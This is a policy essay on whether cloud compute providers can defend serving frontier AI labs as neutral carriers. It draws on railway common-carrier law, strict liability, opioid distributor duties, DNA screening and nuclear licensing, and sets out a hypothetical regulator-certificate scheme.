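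The railway's duty to carry chlorine does not explain why the chlorine escaped. NTSB's *Train Crew Failed to Reline Main Line Switch and Caused Collision* (2005) reports that another Norfolk Southern crew had failed to reset the switch after using the side track. A firm that cannot refuse a cargo is still to blame if it handles that cargo carelessly.

At the 2008 hearing, the Association of American Railroads said its members wanted permission to make shippers cover any liability above $500 million, or above the railway's insurance if that was higher. It said they were not asking to end the common-carrier duty. Norfolk Southern and CSX had each indicated they would stop carrying toxic gases if the law let them. Diane Duren of Union Pacific called the business a "bet-the-company" risk. Small railways said one spill could bankrupt them and leave the victims with nothing.

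Duren also argued that the duty made the public less safe. Because shippers did not pay for the risk of a disaster in transit, they had little reason to make chlorine near the people who used it. One planned site would send 500 to 1,000 new shipments of toxic chemicals over 1,900 miles each, and its owner had chosen the location to be near other raw materials. A similar problem could arise with compute if the rent covers only chips and electricity, because a lab that trains its models carelessly would pay the same as one that spends heavily on safety.

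A railway can't simply price out customers who ship chlorine. In January 2010 the Surface Transportation Board capped Union Pacific's rates for two chlorine routes in Arizona, although the caps were still about three and a half times the variable cost of each trip. Compute providers face no such cap, so they could charge a lab more if it refused to have its models tested.

A chemical industry witness objected that the railways kept imagining the Graniteville accident happening in the middle of Washington, where a train would not be travelling at 50 miles an hour on track without signals. Francis Mulvey, the Board's vice chairman, said that many firms face the possibility of a catastrophe and that railways should bear their share of responsibility for one. Ford West of the Fertilizer Institute, a trade association, offered to help the railways find insurance but would not accept responsibility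 for "a movement that we had no control over".

Each side could therefore blame the other, the shipper because the railway ran the train and the railway because the shipper chose the cargo. A lab and its compute provider could do the same if a model were stolen, with the lab blaming the provider's security for the theft and the provider blaming the lab for the model's danger.

Union Pacific later wrote terms that would make shippers cover all its liabilities except those caused by its own negligence or fault, according to a Surface Transportation Board notice. Under such terms, Norfolk Southern would still have had to pay for Graniteville. But terms between a railway and a shipper don't help the victims if neither can afford the damages. The Association of American Railroads warns in *Common Carrier Obligation* (2023) that no available insurance would fully protect a railway and that a catastrophe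 could leave the public without adequate compensation.

Congress addressed liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute to a further pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The scheme also covers carriers of nuclear fuel. In return for guaranteed funds, the law caps the industry's total liability. Frontier labs and their compute providers have no comparable pool, though Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

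### An exemption for those who had to accept

Sometimes a tank car leaks even though everyone was careful. Duren described a train that a tornado derailed outside Chicago in January 2008. One car holding a toxic gas was badly damaged but did not leak. If it had, the neighbours might have struggled to prove that anyone was negligent.

American courts impose *strict liability* for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Victims do not have to prove negligence, because whoever carries on the activity must pay for the resulting harm even if they took every precaution. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts applying Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* consider factors including how likely and how great the harm is, whether reasonable care would remove the risk, and whether the activity is in common use.

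Section 521 makes an exception for activities that a common carrier has a public duty to carry on. A leading case is *Actiesselskabet Ingrid v. Central Railroad of New Jersey* (1914), which arose after dynamite exploded at a New Jersey pier in 1911 and damaged a steamship. The ship's owners wanted the railway to pay without proof of negligence. A federal appeals court refused because it thought that compelling a railway to carry dynamite and then making it insure everyone nearby against an explosion would be extraordinary.

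Section 521 turns the compulsion ground into a legal rule. A carrier is not strictly liable to strangers harmed by its cargo, because it had to accept that cargo. It was strictly liable for its customers' goods, partly because those customers had to trust it. The *Restatement (Third)*, the current version, extends the exception to any abnormally dangerous activity that the law requires someone to carry on.

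Some judges have rejected the exception. In 1973, boxcars of Navy bombs exploded in a Southern Pacific yard near Roseville, California. In *Chavez v. Southern Pacific* (1976), a federal court held that the railway could be strictly liable even though the law required it to carry the bombs. The court reasoned that a railway can spread the cost of an explosion among its customers, while people who lose their houses cannot. On that reasoning, large compute providers are in a poor position to ask for an exception, because they can afford to pay. They also don't qualify under *Ingrid*, which relied on the carrier's lack of freedom to refuse, because no law makes them accept a frontier lab.

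A provider may not need the exception, because strict liability might not apply at all. A court would have to find that training or running a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, and that the provider, rather than the lab, carries on the activity. Courts are often reluctant to extend strict liability to suppliers. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a switching railway spent nearly $1 million cleaning up a toxic chemical that had leaked from a tank car near Chicago, then sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability, partly because ordinary care can prevent most leaks and negligence law already encourages such care.

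Posner's reasoning would help a provider only if care could make frontier AI safe enough. If a model could cause a disaster that no precaution would reliably prevent, there would be a stronger case for strict liability and for not supplying the lab at all.

### Distributors that must look

Opioid distributors buy painkillers from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. When cities and counties blamed the distributors for the addiction epidemic, the distributors often described themselves as logistics companies. On this view, doctors decided who needed the drugs, pharmacists checked the prescriptions, and the distributors only moved boxes between licensed businesses.

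Federal law requires a drug distributor, unlike a parcel carrier, to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and run a system that detects suspicious orders. These include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart from the customer's normal pattern. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court explained that the distributor must report a suspicious order to the DEA and then either refuse to ship the drugs or investigate. The distributor may ship them only if the investigation removes the suspicion.

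Masters, an Ohio drug distributor, used a computer program that held unusual orders for review. Its staff released many of them without a proper explanation, and sometimes reduced or deleted an order so that it no longer looked unusual. The DEA revoked the company's registration, and the court upheld the revocation. The morphine seller in *Direct Sales* was guilty because it meant to help its customer, but a distributor can lose its registration for failing to ask about an unusual order, even if it didn't intend to help the buyer. A cloud company with a good monitoring system would have the same problem if its staff ignored the warnings.

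Each distributor had the excuse that it saw only its own sales to a pharmacy, which could buy from several distributors. A compute provider could use the same excuse when a lab spreads a training run across several clouds, because it sees only its own part of the run. The three largest distributors settled with most states, agreeing to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also created an independent clearinghouse that combines their data, so that a pharmacy can't avoid attention by splitting its orders.

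Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding county did not join that settlement and went to trial. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question* (2024), they alleged that the distributors kept shipping quantities they "knew or should have known" were more than any legitimate market could use. The distributors won in 2022. The appeals court then asked West Virginia's highest court whether distributing a controlled substance could create a *public nuisance*, a wrong against the community as a whole. The law firm Dechert reports that the state court declined to answer.

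In October 2025 the appeals court answered the question itself, holding that West Virginia law allows such claims over the effects of distributing too many opioids. It overturned the ruling for the distributors. JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) explains that the trial court had ruled for the companies because they acted in good faith. The distributors now face a $2.5 billion claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025).

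The ruling may not last. Alexander (2025) argues in *Fourth Circuit Revives Problematic Public Nuisance Claim* that federal courts should not create new claims under state law without guidance from the state's highest court, and cites the *Restatement (Third)*'s view that public nuisance is a poor fit for harm from products. The distributors maintain that the trial court's findings of fact still stand (Mealey's, *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand*, 2026). By March 2026, each side was accusing the other of misreading the appeals court (Mealey's, *Parties Say Other Side In Public Nuisance Opioid Case Gets 4th Circuit*, 2026).

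The nuisance claim is a shaky precedent for suing a compute provider, but drug distributors' duty to look for suspicious orders comes instead from federal rules that specify what counts as suspicious. Compute providers have no such rules. They would need different ones, because an order for a hundred times the usual number of pills suggests a problem at the pharmacy, while frontier labs routinely place enormous orders for compute.

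### Reading the order

DNA synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers submit online, then mail it to them. Most customers are doing ordinary research, but someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus and try to assemble them.

Many companies that sell synthetic DNA have screened orders since about 2010, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Software compares each sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist checks what the sequence does and asks who the customer is and why they want it. The company can then supply the DNA, refuse, or alert the authorities.

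The United States has mostly relied on guidance and conditions on federal research funding to get DNA suppliers to screen their orders. In 2024 the White House published a framework that would require federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. At the end of 2025 no federal statute required every DNA supplier to screen orders, although separate rules restricted who could possess certain dangerous viruses and DNA that could produce some of them.

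Voluntary screening can miss dangerous orders. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at MIT, reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Suppliers that screen carefully also have higher costs than competitors that don't, and a dangerous customer needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

DNA suppliers are a useful comparison because they had no common-carrier duty and chose their own rules, as compute providers do. Many still decided that they should not ship whatever a stranger ordered. But a DNA supplier has to know the sequence in order to make it, whereas a compute provider can run a program without reading it. A supplier that finds a match with smallpox also learns something definite, while nobody has a list of program code that produces dangerous models.

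### Licences

Nuclear law leaves suppliers little discretion over who receives dangerous material. Plutonium and enriched uranium are *special nuclear material*, which people in the United States generally need authorisation to receive. Before transferring any, a licensed owner must verify that the recipient's licence covers the type, form and amount. It must also report significant transfers to the government. Large exports usually need a separate licence. In deciding whether to grant one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers factors including whether the export would endanger American security.

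A supplier under this system doesn't have to decide whether a power station is well run, because the government has already judged the buyer. The supplier checks the licence, though it may still refuse a licensed buyer for commercial reasons. The railways in *Akron* could be neutral about spent fuel partly because licensed companies shipped and received it.

A neutral supplier in this system also depends heavily on the people who issue the licences. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, set up a fake company and obtained a genuine licence for a small amount of radioactive material within 28 days. They then altered the licence to remove the limit and got suppliers to agree to sell them enough for a small "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactivity. The suppliers had good reason to trust the licence, so the failure was mainly the regulator's.

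No American agency licenses the training of frontier models. An agency that did would have to approve each training run before anyone knew what the model could do. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem, because physicists know how much plutonium makes a bomb, and a kilogram is as dangerous on the day of delivery as it will be a year later. Licensing training might also delay useful research for years, and large labs could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. A licence to release a model would come after testing, when more is known about what the model can do, but it would not cover a model stolen before release.

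### What is a check worth?

Screening costs money and annoys customers, so it makes sense only where it prevents enough harm. In simple terms, a check on a customer is worth making when

> chance of harm × size of harm × share prevented > cost of the check

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a small customer has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and screening would prevent a tenth of such cases:

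> 10^-6 × $10 million × 0.1 = $1

A provider should spend no more than a dollar a year on checking this customer, which might pay for an automatic check of a payment card. Now suppose a frontier lab has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion:

> 10^-4 × $10 trillion × 0.1 = $100 million

On these figures the provider could hire a department to study this lab and the public would still come out ahead. But the answer depends almost entirely on the first number, which is a guess:

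| Chance of a $10 trillion disaster, per lab per year | Value of preventing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $10,000 |

A serious check that costs $5 million a year breaks even if the chance of disaster is one in 200,000. It is therefore worth the money to someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, but not to someone who puts it at one in a million.

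Railways can settle a disagreement like this by counting accidents. With 100,000 carloads of toxic gas a year, a one-in-a-million risk per carload would cause an accident about once a decade. If there were ten frontier labs, each with a one-in-ten-thousand risk a year, a disaster would happen about once in a thousand years. Decades without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the estimate was right, and the labs' technology would have changed completely in the meantime.

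The share prevented is also uncertain. A provider that can see only billing records may prevent nothing. If it turns away a careful lab over a misunderstanding and a careless one takes the chips, the share could be negative. The formula also leaves out the harm from screening, such as research that never happens or the power it gives a few companies to decide who may build AI.

Nor should anyone expect a provider to make this calculation on the public's behalf, since its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If that is $100 billion, then to them the same check is worth

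> 10^-4 × $100 billion × 0.1 = $1 million

A compute provider would reject a safety check that costs $5 million and is worth $100 million to everyone else. Even this estimate assumes that a catastrophe would ruin the provider, which might owe nothing.

### Is compute more like electricity?

Defenders of neutrality can object that compute is unlike the goods in these comparisons. Chlorine and plutonium are dangerous in themselves, but a chip does no harm until someone runs a harmful program on it. Compute is a general-purpose input, like electricity. Power companies supply bakeries, hospitals and some illegal drug laboratories, and nobody expects them to inspect how their customers use the power. On this view, the danger lies in what the customer builds, so the law should regulate AI labs, which know far more about their models than any supplier does.

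That is true of nearly all compute. Making the student explain her birdsong model would be absurd, as the dollar figure in the first calculation shows. The same point is also a good reason to put the main duty on the lab, as California's law does.

A good can have mostly harmless uses and still justify some checks. Most opioids relieve pain and most synthetic DNA goes into ordinary research. Cash is at least as general-purpose as compute, yet American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and may not help a customer avoid the report by splitting a deposit. The bank only has to notice the amount and report it to someone whose job is to investigate, without deciding whether the customer is a criminal.

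Scale could similarly distinguish the risky uses of compute. A rule that applied near SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would not affect almost all customers, and providers could usually tell from billing records which customers it might cover. Electricity suppliers have no equivalent threshold, because a drug laboratory's bill may look like a greenhouse's.

The threshold would still miss some dangers. A model trained only on biological data might need much less compute than a large chatbot and be more useful for designing a pathogen. Someone who stole a finished model could also misuse it without placing a large order. The threshold could also catch training runs that are enormous but harmless.

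A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate it would halve six times in four years, and a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.6 × 10^24. A company with 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilisation could train it in about 45 days. The estimate is uncertain and the trend may not continue. If it did, lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models with the same abilities, and each reduction would bring in more ordinary customers.

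A provider can use the amount of compute to decide which labs to question, but to decide which to refuse, it would need to know how each lab tests its models, protects them from theft, and responds when a test goes badly. Electricity companies don't ask bakeries such questions, but an insurer would ask them of a chemical plant, and a provider that builds a lab's data center has as good an opportunity to ask as the insurer does.

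## Would a legal duty to serve make the defense sound?

Several compute providers build AI models that compete with their customers' models, whereas an insurer that questions a chemical plant does not usually own a rival plant. A safety question from such a provider can look like an attempt to slow a rival down or learn its secrets. Defenders of neutrality can therefore accept that somebody should judge the labs but deny that providers should. A legal duty to serve would stop providers from choosing their customers, as it did for telephone companies. Whether that would make the defense sound depends largely on who judges the labs instead.

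### Who may decide who builds AI?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation has developed the standing argument for neutral infrastructure on the internet, which it treats as a stack of layers. Social networks and websites are at the top. Below them are the companies that host sites, protect them from attack, register their names and carry their traffic. The Foundation argues that these lower-layer companies should not police what people say. They usually can't remove a single post, so they have to take down the whole site, including the pages of users who did nothing wrong. Those users have no contract with the company and nowhere to appeal, and the site may have no other supplier. The Foundation also argues that once a company has shown it can block one site, governments and campaigners will ask it to block others.

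Much of this applies to compute providers. A provider that can't see inside a lab's work can't restrict one part of it without restricting the rest, and few other firms can supply a large cluster. The point about appeals applies less well because a lab has a contract with its provider and lawyers to enforce it, although the people who rely on the lab's models do not.

The main evidence for the worry about governments is Cloudflare's report that authoritarian regimes pressed it harder after it dropped two sites. This is the company's own account, and some of those demands might have come anyway as it grew.

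*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google and Amazon stopped the messaging app Signal from disguising its traffic as that of other websites. The disguise had kept Signal working in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The paper also reports that Amazon has followed China's censorship rules to sell cloud services there. A provider that routinely screened labs might face pressure to cut off one whose chatbot answers questions about Tiananmen Square.

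These are good reasons to distrust providers as judges, but they don't show that labs need no judge. If the provider stands back and no public body steps in, the lab, which is also unelected, decides for itself how much risk other people should bear.

### Rivals as gatekeepers

The public-benefit argument is strongest when cloud providers compete with their customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* points out that the parent companies of the three largest clouds supply, buy from, compete with and invest in the businesses that rent from them. Suppose Google refused a cluster to a lab whose chatbot was overtaking Gemini, and said that the lab tested its models too little. The criticism might be correct, but Google might have overlooked the same weakness in a lab it partly owned. Outsiders, and perhaps even the people at Google who made the decision, would struggle to tell whether it was about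 safety or market share.

Railways once had a similar power over their customers' businesses. Nie and colleagues write that Standard Oil secretly received rebates of up to 50% on its freight while farmers and small firms paid full price. Legislators responded with rules requiring equal terms. Such a rule would stop Google from charging a rival lab more or leaving it at the back of the queue. It would still let Google take labs' conduct into account, as long as Google applied the same standard to all of them, including its own.

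### How closely may a provider look?

Privacy is the third reason to keep providers from judging, and the US Constitution gives it some protection. Lu examines what would happen if the government made providers monitor their customers' training runs.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not apply to private companies acting for their own reasons. The Constitution therefore does not stop a provider from checking whether a lab is breaking its terms of service. If a statute requires the check, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent and hold it to the same limits as the police.

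Courts have made this distinction in cases about images of child abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for known images, because no law required the scanning. Lu expects similar reasoning to protect a rule that made providers report only the training runs they already knew about. A rule that made them examine training data would be more vulnerable. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers now look at the content of customers' models, so they could hardly claim to be doing it for their own purposes.

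Encryption strengthens the customer's position. Some courts have compared an encrypted file to a locked briefcase, whose owner can reasonably expect privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, and courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud. Making a provider build a way around its own encryption would also raise a First Amendment problem. In 2016 Apple argued that an order to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone would compel it to speak, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts fully resolved the issue.

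Lu concludes that regulators should ask for objective facts such as who rented the chips, when, and how much computing they did, while acknowledging that the easiest facts to collect may not be the best indicators of danger. The privacy argument therefore protects the contents of a lab's work much better than its billing records. It also leaves the lab free to show its model to an independent evaluator if a regulator makes that a condition of training.

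A duty to serve would not settle how much the government may see. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The city pointed to the long history of regulating inns, but the Supreme Court answered that requiring innkeepers to lodge all paying guests is quite different from letting officers search without a warrant. It struck down the ordinance because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A scheme for compute would probably need to give providers that chance.

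### Proposals for a neutral cloud

The most detailed proposal is in *How to Regulate the Cloud* by Asad Ramzanali, who also drafted a federal bill to go with it. Section 102 of the bill would bar cloud providers from discriminating among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality. The rule would also cover a provider's own businesses and any company it invests in. Providers could no longer offer discounts for committed spending, give out cloud credits, charge customers for moving their data elsewhere, or put affiliated companies first when chips are scarce. They would have to publish their prices and their policies on denying service.

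This would disrupt the large contracts, which depend on committed spending and private terms. It would also affect the student with her birdsong recordings, because Section 102 makes no exception for credits that go to universities.

Ramzanali describes the rule as covering customers who want "lawful and reasonable use" of the cloud. The provider would be the first to decide what is reasonable. If it turned away two equally careless labs, it could argue that it had treated similar customers alike.

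Section 101 would separate cloud companies from AI developers, much as Congress separated railways from coal mines in 1906. Within a year, a cloud company could no longer own a business that develops or sells AI models, or hold an interest that gave it influence over such a business's strategy or access to its sensitive information. The bill sets no minimum company size, so SpaceX would have to part with either Grok or its compute rental business, and Google would have to separate its cloud from Gemini. After the separation, a provider that refused to serve a lab would at least not be refusing a competitor.

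The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* recommends a dedicated regulator that would keep the cloud open to "all comers" on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. The largest companies would have to sell their cloud businesses, and governments would pay for some public compute for researchers, charities and startups. The regulator would also audit and stress-test the infrastructure, which would check the provider's safety but not the customer's. Railways had a duty to serve all comers and could still insist that dangerous cargo met the safety rules, so a similar duty need not make compute providers ignore how customers use their services.

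Nie and colleagues would have the state commissions that already regulate electricity and water enforce published prices, equal treatment and *interoperability*, meaning that one company's systems work with another's. Some states have tried to treat search engines and social networks as common carriers, and critics have objected that those services tailor what each user sees. Nie and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply to the cloud, because compute is uniform and easy to meter. That is a fair description of hourly rental, but a much less accurate one of a data center designed around one lab.

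Nie and colleagues also object to how Amazon dropped Parler. They think private companies should not be able to make such decisions "unilaterally", which does not rule out a refusal approved by a public body.

### Where the European and British inquiries stand

The European Union is closer than the United States to regulating the largest clouds. Its Digital Markets Act places extra duties on *gatekeepers*, large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, the Commission provisionally decided in June 2026 that both were gatekeepers, even though neither met the Act's numerical thresholds. It cited their size and the cost of switching to a rival. It also thought their AI tools and partnerships had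 become a "decisive factor" when customers chose a cloud.

At the end of November 2026, the final decision was still weeks away. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* quotes two people with direct knowledge who expected the Commission to confirm its findings and add conditions, which they did not describe. The existing duties limit how far gatekeepers may favour their own services and require them to let customers move their data. The companies would have six months to comply and, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*, could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Amazon replied that the rules could make Europe less competitive, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had overlooked Google.

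Britain has been more cautious. Its competition regulator, the CMA, had been expected to investigate whether AWS and Microsoft have *strategic market status* in the cloud, a label that lets it impose rules on firms with entrenched power. In October 2026 it said instead that both were taking "material steps" to give customers more choice. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* reports that they had begun connecting their data centers to rivals', starting with Google's, and had stopped charging customers who move their data to another provider. The CMA wants them to do more, and Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* reports that it may still open a full investigation. It has also proposed the label for Microsoft's business software, which matters for the cloud mainly because customers may want to run that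 software on a rival's machines.

| Proposal or inquiry | Does it demand equal terms? | Does it demand use-blindness? |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Regulate the Cloud* | Yes, in access, price and quality | No, since it protects only lawful and reasonable use |
| Open Markets Institute | Yes, with a duty to serve all comers | Not expressly |
| Nie and colleagues | Yes, under state commissions | In part, since they oppose refusals that a company decides alone |
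| EU gatekeeper rules | In part, through limits on favouring the gatekeeper's own services | No |
| British cloud inquiry | In part, through easier switching | No |

None of these clearly requires a provider to ignore what its customers do. The campaign for a neutral cloud is mostly about prices, queues and self-dealing, so a provider that cited it to support the full neutrality defense would be using an argument for equal terms to justify ignoring how customers use its services.

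### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that governments can't enforce rules on AI labs if they rely on the labs' own reports. They would supplement regulation of the labs by giving compute providers four jobs.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the buildings, machines and network that hold the lab's model. Heim and colleagues think current protection would stop an opportunistic thief but probably not a well-funded team of experts. As a *record keeper*, the provider logs who used its chips and how much, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer.

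As a *verifier*, the provider checks a customer's claims. If a lab says it is training several small models, for instance, the provider checks whether its pattern of compute use better fits one large model. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work, similar to tax audits, and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. As an *enforcer*, the provider withholds compute from a customer who breaks the rules. It could close the account, stop one piece of work, or slow that work down until the customer has the right approval.

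A neutral carrier could do much of this. Telephone companies protect their lines and keep billing records without judging anyone's conversation, and a compute provider can likewise compare a lab's usage with its declaration without forming an opinion about the lab. The conflict arises only in enforcement, when the provider acts on its own judgment. Heim and colleagues would allow this too, suggesting that providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. That would bring back all the worries about providers policing their rivals and acting as unelected judges.

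Two of the group, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, had already proposed a *know-your-customer* scheme in 2023, modelled on banks' checks. It would apply only to customers above a compute threshold, which the government would revise as technology changed. Providers would verify who those customers were, keep records and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because suspending a customer's access, which a provider can do at any time, is easier than recalling a chip from abroad. They also foresaw, as Lu summarises, that a customer could evade the scheme by dividing its project into pieces that each fell below the threshold, or by hiding its identity with shell companies and stolen documents.

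### Rules for foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed part of such a scheme. American providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities. If a provider knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would also have had to report the customer's name, contact details, internet addresses and source of payment. The department would have decided which models were capable enough to require a report.

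The reports on foreign customers' AI training came from an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The checks on those customers' identities came from an order in Trump's first term, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* notes that his second administration has suggested it supports them. Ramzanali's bill would make the department finish the rule within 90 days. It would keep the identity checks but drop the training reports, which some civil society groups had called unworkable and out of proportion to any proven risk.

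American export law has a similar focus. It restricts the shipment of advanced chips to China, but renting out a chip that stays in the United States has generally not counted as an export. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a provider might still need a licence if it knew a Chinese customer's model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department control remote access to chips as well as their shipment.

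These rules and bills deal with foreign customers, so they leave a provider free to serve or refuse an American lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the record-keeping to domestic customers at the frontier. The government would then know who was training large models, but this would not by itself make anyone responsible for deciding whether they should.

### One lab's request

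A law could combine the two kinds of proposal by requiring providers to serve every customer who meets public safety conditions and letting a regulator decide who has met them. The details that follow are invented, because no such scheme exists for frontier AI.

Suppose a lab called Alder wants to rent 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days. That much compute is about three times the threshold in California's law, so Alder needs a certificate. The student and nearly all other customers can pay the listed price without needing a certificate or answering any questions.

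Alder applies to the regulator instead of to the provider. It submits its safety plan, its security arrangements and an independent evaluator's tests of its last model, and says it will train two new models with 1.5 × 10^26 operations each. The provider, which sells a rival chatbot, sees none of this. After 30 days the regulator issues a certificate that limits Alder to 2 × 10^26 operations per model. The provider confirms the certificate with the regulator directly, because a paper certificate can be altered, as the investigators did with a nuclear licence.

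The provider now has a duty to serve, so it must offer Alder the published price and a place in the queue, and it can't refuse because it dislikes Alder's founder or fears Alder's product. It can still refuse if Alder can't pay or no chips are free. The capacity exception could defeat the duty, since a provider could reserve every new building for its own models or for one favoured lab. The law would have to require providers to keep some capacity open, as the FCC did with cable channels, and specify whether they ever have to build more.

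Alder's chips perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, so the first model should be finished on day 44. On day 50, the provider's records still show one unbroken piece of work. At that rate, a single model would pass the limit on day 58. The provider can't see the code and doesn't know whether Alder is cheating or has merely started the second model without pausing. It reports the pattern to the regulator, which asks Alder to explain.

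If the explanation is poor, the regulator can order a pause, and Alder can challenge the order before an independent tribunal within days. The provider obeys and owes Alder nothing for the interruption, like a telephone company that disconnects a bookmaker on official notice. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a mistaken ten-day pause would waste $48 million, and the law would have to specify who bears the loss.

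Alder couldn't hide its training by splitting it between three clouds if the limit applied to Alder as a whole and the regulator added up the providers' reports. Moving abroad might help, and Heim and colleagues warn that any such scheme depends on other countries adopting it. Alder could also build its own data center. Ramzanali's bill does not cover companies that use only their own computers, which makes sense for a rule about fair dealing with customers. The safety conditions, however, would have to apply to labs wherever they train, or they would give an advantage to labs rich enough to own their computers.

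When training ends, the evaluator tests the new models. Alder needs a second certificate before it can rent chips to offer either model to the public.

### Is a regulator a better judge?

The scheme replaces a few powerful companies with one powerful agency. A government that disliked Alder's politics could delay its certificate, and Alder could not turn to another supplier. Cloudflare's worry about authoritarian governments is a reason to find this troubling, because the state would no longer need to pressure a provider. Published criteria, access to the courts and a deadline would help, but the law must specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. If Alder gets its chips automatically, an overworked agency will let dangerous projects through without reviewing them, but if Alder has to wait, the agency can block it by not deciding.

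A duty to serve also stops providers from acting as a second check on dangerous requests. Suppose the regulator wrongly approves 20 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a provider free to refuse would catch 10 of those 20. The provider might also turn away 10 of every 100 safe requests, some because they came from rivals. The case for a duty to serve is stronger if the regulator is competent and providers have conflicts of interest, and weaker if the regulator is slow or knows much less than they do.

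The law could keep part of the second check by letting a provider with evidence against Alder ask the regulator to reconsider. In an emergency, the provider could suspend service for up to three days while the regulator decided. The provider would have to give its reasons, which would make it harder to disguise a commercial attack as a safety concern.

### What would pass to the state?

Under this scheme the regulator would decide whether Alder may have the compute. If Alder's model later caused a disaster that neither the regulator nor the provider had reason to expect, the provider could truthfully say that it had no choice about serving Alder, which is the compulsion excuse that compute providers now lack. Anyone asking why Alder got the compute would have to ask the regulator, and voters could replace the politicians who oversee the regulator.

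Injured people might still get no compensation. Federal law generally bars suits against the United States over decisions that involve policy judgment, and certifying a lab might well be such a decision. The provider would then have an excuse, the government would have immunity, and Alder might have no money left. A legislature that made providers serve labs would therefore also need a fund for victims, like the one the nuclear industry pays into.

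The provider would still be responsible for its own work, including guarding the model, keeping accurate records and carrying out a stop order promptly. It could not use the certificate as a defense if it knew something the regulator did not. For example, if its engineers heard that Alder had faked its test results and the provider said nothing, it would have helped to keep the regulator ignorant.

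The duty would also cover only standard service at the published price. A provider that invested in Alder, sold Alder's models or lent it engineers to speed up training would be choosing to do so, and would have to defend those choices as it would today.

### Who wrote the rules?

A legal duty to serve is a weaker defense for a provider that helped shape the law. Suppose a provider persuades Congress to set the threshold for certificates at 10^28 operations instead of 10^26, which exempts most of its large customers. Two years later, a lab that no regulator has examined uses 10^27 operations to train a model that does terrible damage. The provider can say that the law required it to serve the lab, but the lab was exempt partly because the provider had lobbied for the higher threshold.

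The law would probably not punish the lobbying. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry and disguised some of it as the work of independent citizens. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not forbid people to seek laws that would harm their competitors, even by deceptive means.

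The provider is harder to excuse morally, and its share of the responsibility depends on how it made its case. If it argued openly that smaller models were safe, published its evidence and faced critics who published theirs, the legislators made an informed decision and most of the responsibility is theirs. If it knew of dangerous incidents below the threshold and kept them quiet, it can't use the legislators' judgment as an excuse, because it withheld information they needed to judge well. Its influence matters too, since a company that pays for a national campaign has done more to shape the law than a small cloud firm that signed a joint letter.

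A provider that stays out of the debate may also bear some responsibility. The 22 railways that objected to carrying nuclear waste had never commented on the safety rules they considered too weak. A compute provider sees how several labs use its machines, so it has information that neither the regulator nor any single lab has. If that information suggests that the conditions are too weak, the provider should tell the regulator, even if it would lose customers under stricter ones.
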